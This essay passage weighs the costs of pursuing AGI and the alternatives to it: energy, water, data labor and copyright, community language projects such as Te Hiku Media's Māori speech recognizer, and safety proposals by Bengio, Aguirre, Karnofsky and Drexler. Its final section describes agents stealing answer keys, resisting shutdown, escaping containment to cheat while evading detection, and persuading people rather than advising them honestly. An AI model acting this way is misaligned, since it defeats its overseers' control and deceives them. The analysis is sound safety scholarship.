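Generality explains part of the gap. A narrow classifier chooses between two labels, whereas a general model has to choose the word "positive" from its whole vocabulary. Model size also matters. Among question-answering models of roughly similar size, the gap is a little over threefold, compared with thirtyfold on science questions. For summarization, where both kinds of model have to generate text, Luccioni and colleagues attribute most of the difference to size. The narrow summarizers had at most 600 million parameters, and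 the largest general model had 11 billion.

Those models are small and old by today's standards, but a newer test supports the same conclusion. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) found that traditional classifiers always used less energy than large language models, and that the most accurate model was a traditional classifier. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on examples of the task, while the language models were given only instructions, but anyone with enough labeled examples can train a classifier the same way.

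A single general model's energy use can also vary widely with the task. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, used 23 times as much energy per response when reasoning through problems as when chatting, because its answers were longer and each token took more energy. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public offices, found that energy per request varied 63-fold, far more than quality did. An office could therefore save a lot of energy by choosing a smaller general model. Narrow models can also be larger than necessary. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates energy savings of over 40% from moving translation and image generation to smaller but adequate models.

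Luccioni and colleagues accept that training one general model in place of many narrow ones can save energy, and their figures allow a rough estimate of when it does. Averaged over three tasks, the largest BLOOMz model used 0.104 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 1,000 requests, while the narrow models used about 0.018 kWh, or 0.086 kWh less. Adapting the smallest BLOOMz model after its original training took 543 kWh. If adapting a narrow model takes as much energy, the general model uses less energy overall on any task requested fewer than about 6.3 million times. Google Search receives that many queries in about a minute, but a small museum's catalog might never receive that many. The break-even point is probably lower, because the BLOOMz adaptation covered many tasks at once.

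In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) cite energy use as a reason not to pursue AGI through ever larger models. They propose that a small general model divide each request among specialist models, and they expect this to use orders of magnitude less energy because only the relevant specialists would run. Some large models already get part of this saving by using only some of their parameters for each token. Coordinating specialists also takes energy. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites a comparison of small models in which a team of agents added overhead for little gain over a single agent with tools.

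### Energy per request and total demand

The energy needed for a simple request has fallen quickly. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television and 33 times less than a year earlier. This figure includes idle machines and cooling; counting mainly the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh. It excludes training, and a median doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) estimates a similar median of 0.31 Wh for the largest models, and calculates that total energy use can more than double if one request in ten needs long reasoning.

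Data centers' total electricity demand is rising. The usual figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centers at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. According to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, the agency's November 2026 outlook projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030 and a 70% rise in data centers' CO₂ emissions.

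Total energy use can grow even as each text request uses less energy. Suppose people send 10 billion text requests a day at 0.3 Wh each. That uses 3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, or 1.1 TWh a year. If engineers then cut the energy of a text request tenfold, but 2% of requests become jobs for an agent at 100 Wh each, the figure Ritchie assumes in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the text requests use only 0.3 GWh a day but the agents use 20 GWh. The yearly total rises to 7.4 TWh, almost seven times the original.

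Even 7.4 TWh is a small part of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Ritchie cites an IEA calculation that all the world's text requests, at a generous 1 Wh each, account for about 2% of that amount. Companies do not disclose what uses the rest. Training explains some of it, but some of the largest models reportedly took less than 1 TWh each to train. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI inside other products, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. Several of these are narrow uses, so if Ritchie is right, abandoning AGI would not reduce a good part of today's consumption.

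AGI is more closely connected to future energy demand than to current demand. Kauf (2026) says in the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* that the projected growth depends on new uses such as agents. Autonomy is part of OpenAI's definition of AGI, and a system that works alone for hours uses far more energy than one that answers a question.

Clean power would reduce emissions without changing the goal of building AGI, but how much of it companies will use depends on where they build data centers. Kitson reports that the IEA expects renewables to meet about 70% of data centers' electricity needs in the European Union by 2030, while natural gas supplies around 60% in the United States and coal supplies nearly half for AI data centers in China.

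Supporters also argue that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as monitoring power grids and tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035 if barriers to wider use come down. That is about 3,600 TWh, almost four times its April projection for data centers' electricity use in 2030, though the saving covers all forms of energy, not just electricity. Hao points to similar projects documented by the nonprofit Climate Change AI and says none involves large-scale models. The savings therefore support the use of AI but give little reason to pursue AGI.

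### Water and local opposition

Elsworth and colleagues estimate that a median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. They also list the French company Mistral's figure of 45 milliliters for a typical 400-token response, but that figure covers the model's whole life cycle, so the two are not comparable.

Some published figures have been badly wrong. Hao's book said that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, part of Chile's capital, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's residents. Hao corrected this after the writer Andy Masley pointed out that a unit error had made the figure about 1,000 times too high.

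Data centers can use a large share of local water and electricity. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but, by Ritchie's figures, more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

Residents have sometimes stopped or changed data center projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that met local resistance and stalled between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers had abandoned or lost $18 billion of these projects, and the rest were delayed. In Chile, Google said it would redesign its Cerrillos project to use air cooling after a court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024. Fear of higher electricity bills also drives opposition. The IEA says new demand can raise prices where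 supply is tight but lower them where there is spare capacity. These disputes are about the size and location of data centers, which would strain the grid in the same way if they were used to stream films.

### The people who label the data

Data workers write sample answers, rank a model's replies, and label harmful text so that software can learn to filter it. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, whose workers in Kenya labeled passages describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Workers told TIME they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said it expected 70 per shift, that pay could reach $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

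In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, workers investigate their own workplaces. The sociologist Milagros Miceli leads the project, with support from Gebru's research institute and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. In one of its reports, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, describes colleagues who developed mental illness and drug dependency. They were screening posts for a social network, which would need moderators even if nobody built general models.

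Pay varies widely within the industry. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that contractors in the United States who rated Gemini's answers were paid starting at $16 an hour. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in October that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour. All of these people worked on general models, so generality cannot explain why some earned so little. Where they lived and what other work they could get are better explanations.

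Generality affects what workers have to read. A model that learns from the open web and accepts any request can produce any kind of abuse, so its makers need workers to label examples of every kind for its filters. Building an Icelandic speech recognizer doesn't require anyone to label descriptions of torture. Better models may take over some of this work, and OpenAI proposed in 2023 that GPT-4 could relieve human moderators.

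Higher wages would have cost OpenAI very little. Its contracts with Sama totaled about $200,000, so paying five times as much would have cost $1 million, at a time when Microsoft was investing billions. Workers have also asked for counseling and secure contracts, and about 150 of them voted in Nairobi in 2023 to form a union. A company could meet all these demands and still build AGI. Hao also objects to who owns the result. She argues that countries without capital offer their people, minerals and data to get a place in the industry, but the wealth still accumulates elsewhere. Better wages would not solve that problem, though a foreign company selling narrow systems could also create it.

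### Collecting data for every purpose

Data is more closely linked to generality than energy or labor is. Developers of a speech recognizer for a clinic can leave out recordings unrelated to clinics, but developers of a general-purpose model have a reason to collect everything they can, because any text might help with a future request.

The pursuit of scale can also lead developers of more limited AI products to collect data in bulk. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Hao quotes the leaders of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, as calling data "the last frontier of colonization". They object that companies take a community's language and sell it back as a service.

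General models are trained on more data than anyone can inspect, so documentation suffers. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues warned in 2021 of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is left undocumented and becomes too large to document later. One example is LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion captioned images. Viewing each image for one second, without sleep, would take a person more than 150 years. In December 2023 Stanford researchers confirmed that the collection included over 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. Its publisher withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024, which shows that automated checks can repair some of the damage once somebody knows what to look for.

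Belova and colleagues recommend training on smaller collections drawn from textbooks, research articles and organizations' internal documents, which requires choosing a subject first. They argue that a small model can learn more from each page of such material, and smaller collections are also easier to check.

Courts have mostly considered how companies obtained and used copyrighted works. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its model harmed the market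 for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

Ross Intelligence, the developer of a narrow system, fared worse in court. It had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to train a search tool for lawyers that competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own product. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected its fair use defense in February 2025, and Ross appealed. Judge Alsup's reasoning suggests that generality can help a developer, because a model with many uses looks less like a substitute for any one book. Judge Chhabria's reasoning suggests that generality can also hurt, since a model that can write anything may compete with every author it learned from.

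European courts also reached different results, though none of these rulings forbids general models. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorized and could reproduce.

Developers could keep pursuing AGI and license the material they train on. At $3,000 per book, the rate in Anthropic's settlement of a piracy claim, seven million books would cost $21 billion, though a license might cost much less. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments could afford licenses far more easily than a university or a community group. A licensing rule meant to protect authors might therefore leave AGI development to the few companies that critics already consider too powerful.

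Payment for data goes to whoever owns the rights, who may not be the person the material is about. Someone who described an illness on a public forum years ago has no publisher to negotiate for them. A developer that collects data from hundreds of millions of people can't realistically ask each one for permission, though this is feasible for a project that records a few hundred speakers for one purpose.

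## Task-specific systems built by and for communities

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record their voices for a speech recognizer, and about 2,500 did within ten days. Gebru and Hao both cite the station as an example of how AI development could work without AGI as its goal. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, wants many more such projects. DAIR's *Many models for many people* describes an effort to support small organizations that build task-specific models for their own communities.

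### A recognizer for te reo Māori

From 1867, New Zealand law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat children who spoke te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that after many Māori moved to cities, the share who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. The government made te reo an official language in 1987 and began funding tribal radio stations three years later. Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes and has spent decades recording elders who grew up speaking the language.

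In 2013, elders and other native speakers backed the station's move into digital media, according to its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*. The station built its own website for the archive because uploading recordings to Google or Facebook would have given those companies rights over them. In 2016, it set out to interview speakers in their nineties and show learners a transcript beside each interview, but few people knew the language well enough to write the transcripts.

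A speech recognizer could help, but training one required transcribed recordings, and the station had too few. Many learners who could not transcribe an elder's speech could still read a sentence aloud, so the staff chose sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to record them. Each recording then came with a correct transcript. Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings, and dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed for it. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. In total, people sent in about 200,000 recordings, which came to 310 hours of speech.

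The team used these recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and reported 86% accuracy. According to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), the station then switched to a newer design from the chipmaker NVIDIA, expanded the training audio from about 400 hours to 5,000, and cut the word error rate from 27% to 10% on its own test set. An accuracy of 86% would normally mean an error rate of 14% rather than 27%, so the early figures probably come from different tests. An article on NVIDIA's blog, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), gives 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English.

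The station held back one version of the model even though its error rate had improved. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, but they still spell it with "wh". Earlier versions had handled this correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data caused the error, since English speakers write an "h" sound as "h". It then added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages, and released the model once its language specialists were satisfied. The held-back version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense, but the specialists would have accepted that fault because either word gives a grammatical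 sentence.

This is close to the testing that Gebru and Torres ask for. The station knew who its users were and had people who could recognize a serious failure, whereas the faulty version would have looked better on word error rate alone. A large company could hire such specialists too, but it would need them for every region of every language it covers.

### The license and the refusal to sell

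Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, and the people who made them still own them. Its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, gives organizations access to the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefit back to Māori. The terms for Kaituhi, its online transcription service, also forbid customers from using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this rule, a competitor could use Kaituhi to transcribe thousands of hours of audio and train its own speech recognizer on the transcripts.

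The Pulitzer Center article raised doubts about whether anyone could enforce the license, but Mozilla began exploring similar terms for its public collection of donated voice recordings. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the license the default for Māori cultural content at a government lab.

Gebru told the AI Now Institute that when an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused because everything it does has to serve Māori first. Te Hiku also objected in 2018 when the American translation company Lionbridge approached te reo speakers directly, offering to pay them for work that would help develop speech recognition. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) quotes Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's technology chief, calling this "the icing on the cake of colonisation". Lionbridge replied that technology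 often ignored minority languages.

The refusal protected the station's archive but could not keep the language out of general models. Whisper's training data already included Māori audio from the web. Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write fluent te reo, in the standard form that schools teach, after their makers collected Māori text and audio without permission. Te Hiku still controls a large collection of regional speech from people born as early as the late 19th century, which those companies probably lack. Hill's *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026) reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig told a conference in November 2026 that such material should stay in Māori hands.

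### Lesan, Ghana NLP and Meta's 200 languages

Lesan translates Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. Its co-founder Asmelash Teka Hadgu lives in Berlin, where his son will probably prefer English, while Hadgu's parents in Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. *Timnit Gebru* (Rebernik, 2023) describes Hadgu's hope that a speech translator will let his parents tell the boy bedtime stories. Ghana NLP, founded by Paul Azunre, makes Khaya, a translator for Ghanaian languages.

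In 2022, Meta announced No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a single model that translates 200 languages, and said it produced high-quality results for 55 African languages. Lesan lost investors because of such announcements, and Gebru says that some potential backers told the small companies to close. People at OpenAI and elsewhere reportedly warned the companies that OpenAI would soon put them out of business and that they should sell it their data cheaply. Potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru heard all this from the companies and does not name the investors, so it is hard to tell how many deals the companies lost.

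*Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) examined Meta's claim, starting with the training data. Eight websites supplied nearly a fifth of the Amharic sentences whose source Meta had recorded, and none of them publishes text written by Amharic speakers. The researchers inferred that the sentences came from translation programs, which would mean Meta had trained its translator partly on other programs' output, including their mistakes.

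They also found sentence pairs in Meta's test set that matched Google Translate's output word for word, though they gave examples and had not yet counted the matches. The test included names like Trafalgar Square and Harvard Law School but hardly any locally important places or people. A model could therefore do well on the test and still mistranslate the name of a town in Tigray.

Finally, the researchers tested translation between English and Twi, a Ghanaian language with about 9 million speakers. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. Meta's model has separate settings for two Twi dialects, and the table gives the better of the two results.

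| Test | Khaya | Google Translate | Meta's NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Twi, everyday speech | 15.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 |
| English to Twi, news | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Twi to English, everyday speech | 29.7 | 28.0 | 6.9 |
| Twi to English, news | 8.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 |

These scores are good evidence that Meta oversold its model, at least the version tested. That version had 600 million parameters, far fewer than Meta's largest, which may have done better. The scores are much weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that large companies' tools are often "provably inferior" to local ones. Google beat Khaya in three of the four tests, two of them by tiny margins, and in the fourth row even Meta's model beat Khaya. The everyday sentences also came from a dataset that Azunre had helped build, which may have favored Khaya. The paper gives no scores for Lesan.

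NLLB and Google Translate are also narrow systems, since they only translate. The dispute between Meta and local companies such as Lesan is mainly about whether one distant company should serve 200 languages or many local ones should serve a few each. A company that gave up AGI could still build a translator that drives away Lesan's investors.

### Gebru's federation

Gebru suggests that small language companies form a federation. They would share data with each other, and a customer who needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could reach all of them through a single interface. Customers could get more languages without any company having to pretend to understand a country it doesn't know.

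Te Hiku already runs something similar for broadcasting. About 20 Māori radio stations publish through its platform, and each controls its own material. Sharing training data would be harder because Te Hiku's license requires that the benefits return to Māori, so it could not simply give its recordings to a company in Accra. The technical gain would also vary, because data helps most when the languages are related. A Cook Islands researcher who started from te reo data reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings. Twi and Amharic have much less in common. A federation could avoid part of the problem by sharing software and sending each request to the member responsible for the language involved, without moving any recordings.

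The members would also share computers. DAIR is building its own cluster, a small data center, and Gebru says that a one-time investment of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. On those figures, the cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks. But a purchase price doesn't include electricity, cooling, space, repairs, staff to run the machines, or replacement chips, most of which cloud companies include in their rates.

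Even with generous allowances for those costs, owning looks cheaper for a busy group. If the cluster lasts four years, which comes to $100,000 a year, and costs another $200,000 a year to run, the total is 15% of the $2 million cloud bill. However, that bill presumably covers machines that are available all year. A group that needed them for fewer than about 55 days a year could rent them for less than owning them would cost. Lesan or Ghana NLP might train a new model only a few times a year, so sharing a cluster makes more sense for them than buying one each.

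### Specialist and general models compared

Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) recounts that in 2017 Google worked on a campaign to help people pronounce Māori place names, then told its partners that its voice platform could not recognize te reo. Large companies' systems have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. In September 2025, Semafor relayed a finding that ChatGPT recognized only 10% to 20% of requests written in Hausa, a language with more than 90 million speakers. That figure is over a year old and may no longer hold.

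ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, publishes results for Māori on FLEURS, a public test of speech recognition in many languages. Its own recognizer, Scribe, had a word error rate of 15.6%, against 36.5% for Whisper large-v3 and 42.3% for Gemini Flash 2. Gemini, the only general-purpose model of the three, did worst, although Google has released much stronger models since. Te Hiku's 10% is lower than all three rates, but it comes from a different test. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that global companies set too low a standard for te reo pronunciation. He may well be right, but confirming it would require an independent test on the same recordings.

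Adapting a model to one language can make up for a large difference in size. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* gives the small version of Whisper, after extra training on Māori, an error rate of 30.5% on FLEURS. That is lower than the rate ElevenLabs gives for Whisper large-v3, which has more than six times as many parameters. The extra training used recordings from the same collection as the test, so the gain on other recordings might be smaller.

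Sometimes a ready-made model is the better choice. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) worked with the New Zealand Chinese Association on interviews with elders who mix English with Cantonese and Taishanese, a related variety. They estimated that transcribing the nearly 13 hours of recordings by hand would take 508 hours. Whisper, a ready-made model, produced a draft in five hours. Its best version had a word error rate of 12.1% on a sample of under ten minutes from one interview. People still had to correct the draft, especially where speakers left English. Two versions of Whisper transcribed an elder's "go to hell", said in Cantonese and Taishanese, as "New Zealand or New Zealand". But the group got a useful first draft without training a model, and training a specialist recognizer would have required transcribed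 Taishanese that the group did not have.

The error rate that people can tolerate depends on the job. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) tested a recognizer for Ikema Miyakoan, spoken on islands in southern Japan, whose output differed from human transcripts on 25% to 30% of characters. The two transcribers still worked faster from its drafts. Their own transcripts differed from each other on 46% of words, partly because the language has no settled spelling. A recognizer like this can save an expert some time, though it could not produce subtitles on its own.

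Community projects offer little competition to general models in open-ended writing. A chatbot can answer a learner's question about grammar, which Te Hiku's speech recognizer cannot do. The community projects have a clearer advantage in regional speech and in languages that large companies have not reached. In *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre*, the founder of Ghana NLP says that large companies now cover bigger languages such as Twi and Ewe, but that his group still covers more Ghanaian languages than anyone else.

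### Borrowed models and public money

These projects rely on other organizations' technology. Te Hiku started from Mozilla's model, then adopted NVIDIA's open-source toolkit and trained on eight NVIDIA chips in a machine it bought at half price. A newer Māori voice project at the University of Waikato needed less than eight hours of recordings to make a synthetic voice. According to Telkom University's copy of the IEEE Spectrum article (2026), the project used Piper, an open-source program that runs offline on an ordinary computer.

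Most of what these groups borrowed is itself narrow, so their success doesn't depend on anyone pursuing AGI. Whisper is a more awkward case because it came from OpenAI, which does pursue AGI, and no tribe or startup could easily have gathered as much training audio. If OpenAI stopped releasing such models, groups that have already downloaded Whisper could keep using it, but they would have to find improvements elsewhere. Public datasets may reduce this dependence. The African Next Voices project released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, according to Semafor. That averages 500 hours per language, more than Te Hiku had for its first models.

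Releasing data openly also helps competitors. Azunre says that Meta built NLLB partly on Twi data that Ghana NLP had released for anyone to use. Twi speakers gained another translation tool, but Ghana NLP had helped a much richer rival. Te Hiku's license is meant to prevent this, but it also keeps the data from well-meaning developers.

Te Hiku relies heavily on the state. Its recognizer began with a government grant in 2018, and Scoop reported an award of NZ$13 million for its language platform in 2019. It sells access to some of its tools, but its principles limit what it can earn. Radio New Zealand let the station use old broadcasts to improve its tools, but the conditions in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) ruled out any financial gain from access to the recordings.

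Public funding is reasonable for a project to revive a language, since New Zealand already pays for Māori radio and schools for the same reason. It helps Lesan less, because Lesan has to persuade investors that Google will not offer the same service for free. Many groups are also much smaller than the Māori. The Makah, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest, have only about a dozen speakers of their language left, so a contest like Te Hiku's could not produce 300 hours of speech.

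### Who speaks for a community

Five tribes oversee Te Hiku through their trustees, and it consulted elders before it began. Local people therefore have far more influence over it than over OpenAI. But te reo also belongs to many other tribes, and it is an official language that the government wants everyone to use.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, raises this problem in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* Taiuru admires Te Hiku's work but thinks it had a conflict of interest when it opposed Lionbridge, a larger competitor for the same recordings. Taiuru argues that no person or tribe owns te reo, and that interpreters and native speakers have the most to lose from automatic translation, whoever builds the software. Te Hiku could answer that it returns the benefits to Māori and Lionbridge would not. That is a good reason for speakers to choose Te Hiku, but it does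 not give Te Hiku the right to decide for those who would rather take Lionbridge's money.

Members of a small community can also disagree about how their data should be used. The elders in the New Zealand Cantonese project kept the rights to their own recordings. One wanted anyone to be able to use theirs without asking, while another would allow release only after their own death. A single license for the whole community would have gone against the wishes of at least one of them.

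## Safety proposals to build tools instead of autonomous general AI

Safety advocates oppose AGI because they think people could lose control of a system that can rent a server and copy itself there. Te Hiku Media's speech recognizer can make transcription errors, but nobody expects to lose control of it because it can't copy itself this way. Many of these advocates would still allow AI that is very broad or very capable, as long as people direct it.

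### How people could lose control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an agent can end up with the wrong goal. One is goal misspecification, in which the developers' instructions leave out something they care about. An agent told to get the highest score on a test could steal the answer key and still be following its instructions. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns a goal that matches the developers' goal during training but departs from it later. If an agent always scored well by obeying, it may have learned either to obey or to score well, and testers cannot tell which until the two goals conflict.

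A wrong goal is more dangerous if the operator can't switch the agent off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent shutdown and to acquire money and computers, because these help it achieve the goal. Bengio and his co-authors expect such subgoals to emerge whatever goal the developers choose. To act on them, an agent would need the ability to foresee that someone will intervene, broad enough knowledge of people and computers to prevent the intervention, and the autonomy to act without permission. A system that lacks any one of the three should therefore remain under control.

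The argument is weakest when applied to breadth. A narrow system is still unsafe in this respect if its one skill is a means of escape, such as breaking into computers.

The incidents of 2026 support part of the argument. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. This is good evidence of misspecification, and it shows that an agent can escape in pursuit of a goal as ordinary as a test score. It is much weaker evidence that people will permanently lose control of AI, since OpenAI could still cut its models off from the internet afterward.

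### Closing the gates

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on governments to "close the gates" to full AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and defines full AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Under his proposal, governments could reopen the gates if scientists learn to build such systems safely and humanity as a whole decides to go ahead.

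Aguirre's proposal forbids less than it seems to. *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, would allow general systems at human but not superhuman level. A system that only matched a well-educated adult would be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but could be legal under Aguirre's proposal. The chapter would also allow AlphaGo, which plays one board game better than any person, and broad, able "oracles" that only answer questions. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the three properties need much more careful management than systems with one.

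Developers could also combine several components into a broadly capable system, if it stays under human control. For Aguirre, this means that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part comes with a guarantee, which consists of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that AI will help engineers prove some of these properties mathematically, for example that a person can always shut a program down. Smith's objection to proofs of correctness applies here, because a proof that the off switch stops a program on one computer does not cover a copy running on another unless the specification mentions copies.

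Aguirre proposes four measures to enforce the rule:

1. **Compute accounting.** Companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run models, and inspectors would have technical means to verify the figures.
2. **Compute caps.** Governments would limit computation for training, to keep models from becoming too powerful, and for operation, to keep them from working too fast. Security features in AI chips would help enforce the limits.
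3. **Strict liability.** Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from this rule.
4. **Tiered regulation.** Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and control before building them. Weaker or more specialized systems would face lighter rules.

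The measures depend on one another. Governments cannot enforce a cap on computation without accounting, and they can verify the accounts because only a few companies make the specialized chips. Liability is needed to distinguish an oracle from an agent, since the same amount of computation can train either and a cap treats them alike.

Suppose an autonomous agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool that waits for a person's approval, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. If victims had to prove carelessness and succeeded one time in ten, the company's expected cost would be $2 million a year, and it would choose the agent. Strict liability would raise the expected cost to $20 million a year, making the tool more profitable. Strict liability works this way only for damage the company can pay for. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed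 everyone, so for the worst cases Aguirre has to rely on the caps and on guarantees given in advance.

Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, but argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on the length of the wait. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million, or 7% of the people now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. Even if AGI would have saved all of them, fewer people would be expected to die with the delay if it lowered the chance that AGI kills everyone by more than 7 percentage points. People who think the risk is far below 7% have a reason to reject the delay, while many who accept Aguirre's argument think it is higher.

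He says "maybe" when asked whether people can manage powerful tools, because the tools could help someone make chemical weapons, or impersonate or manipulate people. He wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. His own rule is another reason for restrictions, because anyone who downloads an oracle can connect it to software that lets it act.

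### Who gains power from AGI

Companies and governments often want AGI because they expect it to make them powerful. Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), disputes that expectation. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, he argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb power" instead of giving it to people as a tool does. Winning a race to build AGI would then not bring the power that motivated it. Aguirre had already described a contest between the United States and China as "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first".

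This can happen even if the system is not hostile. If a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, checking each one for a minute would take 167 hours, the daily work of about 21 full-time employees. If the agents became ten times faster, the company would need about 210. At some point it would stop checking most decisions, and its managers would keep their formal authority but have little actual control.

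Shareholders can't check most of a company's decisions either, but they can replace the managers, and a court will back them. The owner of an AI system likewise needs to be able to withdraw it and stay in business. A firm can do this if it keeps staff who know the work, but if it has let them all go, switching off its agents may mean closing the business, even if the agents have never resisted. Aguirre's claim seems right about firms that have let all those staff go, but it is less clear that every firm would do so.

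### The tool proposal of 2012

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping powerful AI as a tool. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but doesn't try to make anyone take one.

He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data, and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but presents the result to a person, along with the likely effects and the alternatives. He argued that programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the action, and he thought the institute had neglected this option.

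Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a misleading example because drivers know what they want from a route and can easily see whether they got it. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and far more consequences than anyone could read. The program would have to choose which consequences to show, and it would need to know which ones people care about to choose well. That is close to the problem of giving an agent the right goals. People could also carry out a harmful plan because they did not understand it.

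His reply shows that a tool can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent. People who carry out a tool's plan over several months can stop when something looks wrong. This protection weakens as plans become harder to understand, and it depends on the tool's advice being honest. If developers reward a tool for getting its advice accepted, it may become good at persuading people instead of advising them honestly.

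### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a way to avoid training AI advice services to persuade clients. A service can estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option on the assumption that the client chooses it, and developers can reward it for accurate estimates rather than for the client's choice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favor products whose messages are dangerously appealing.

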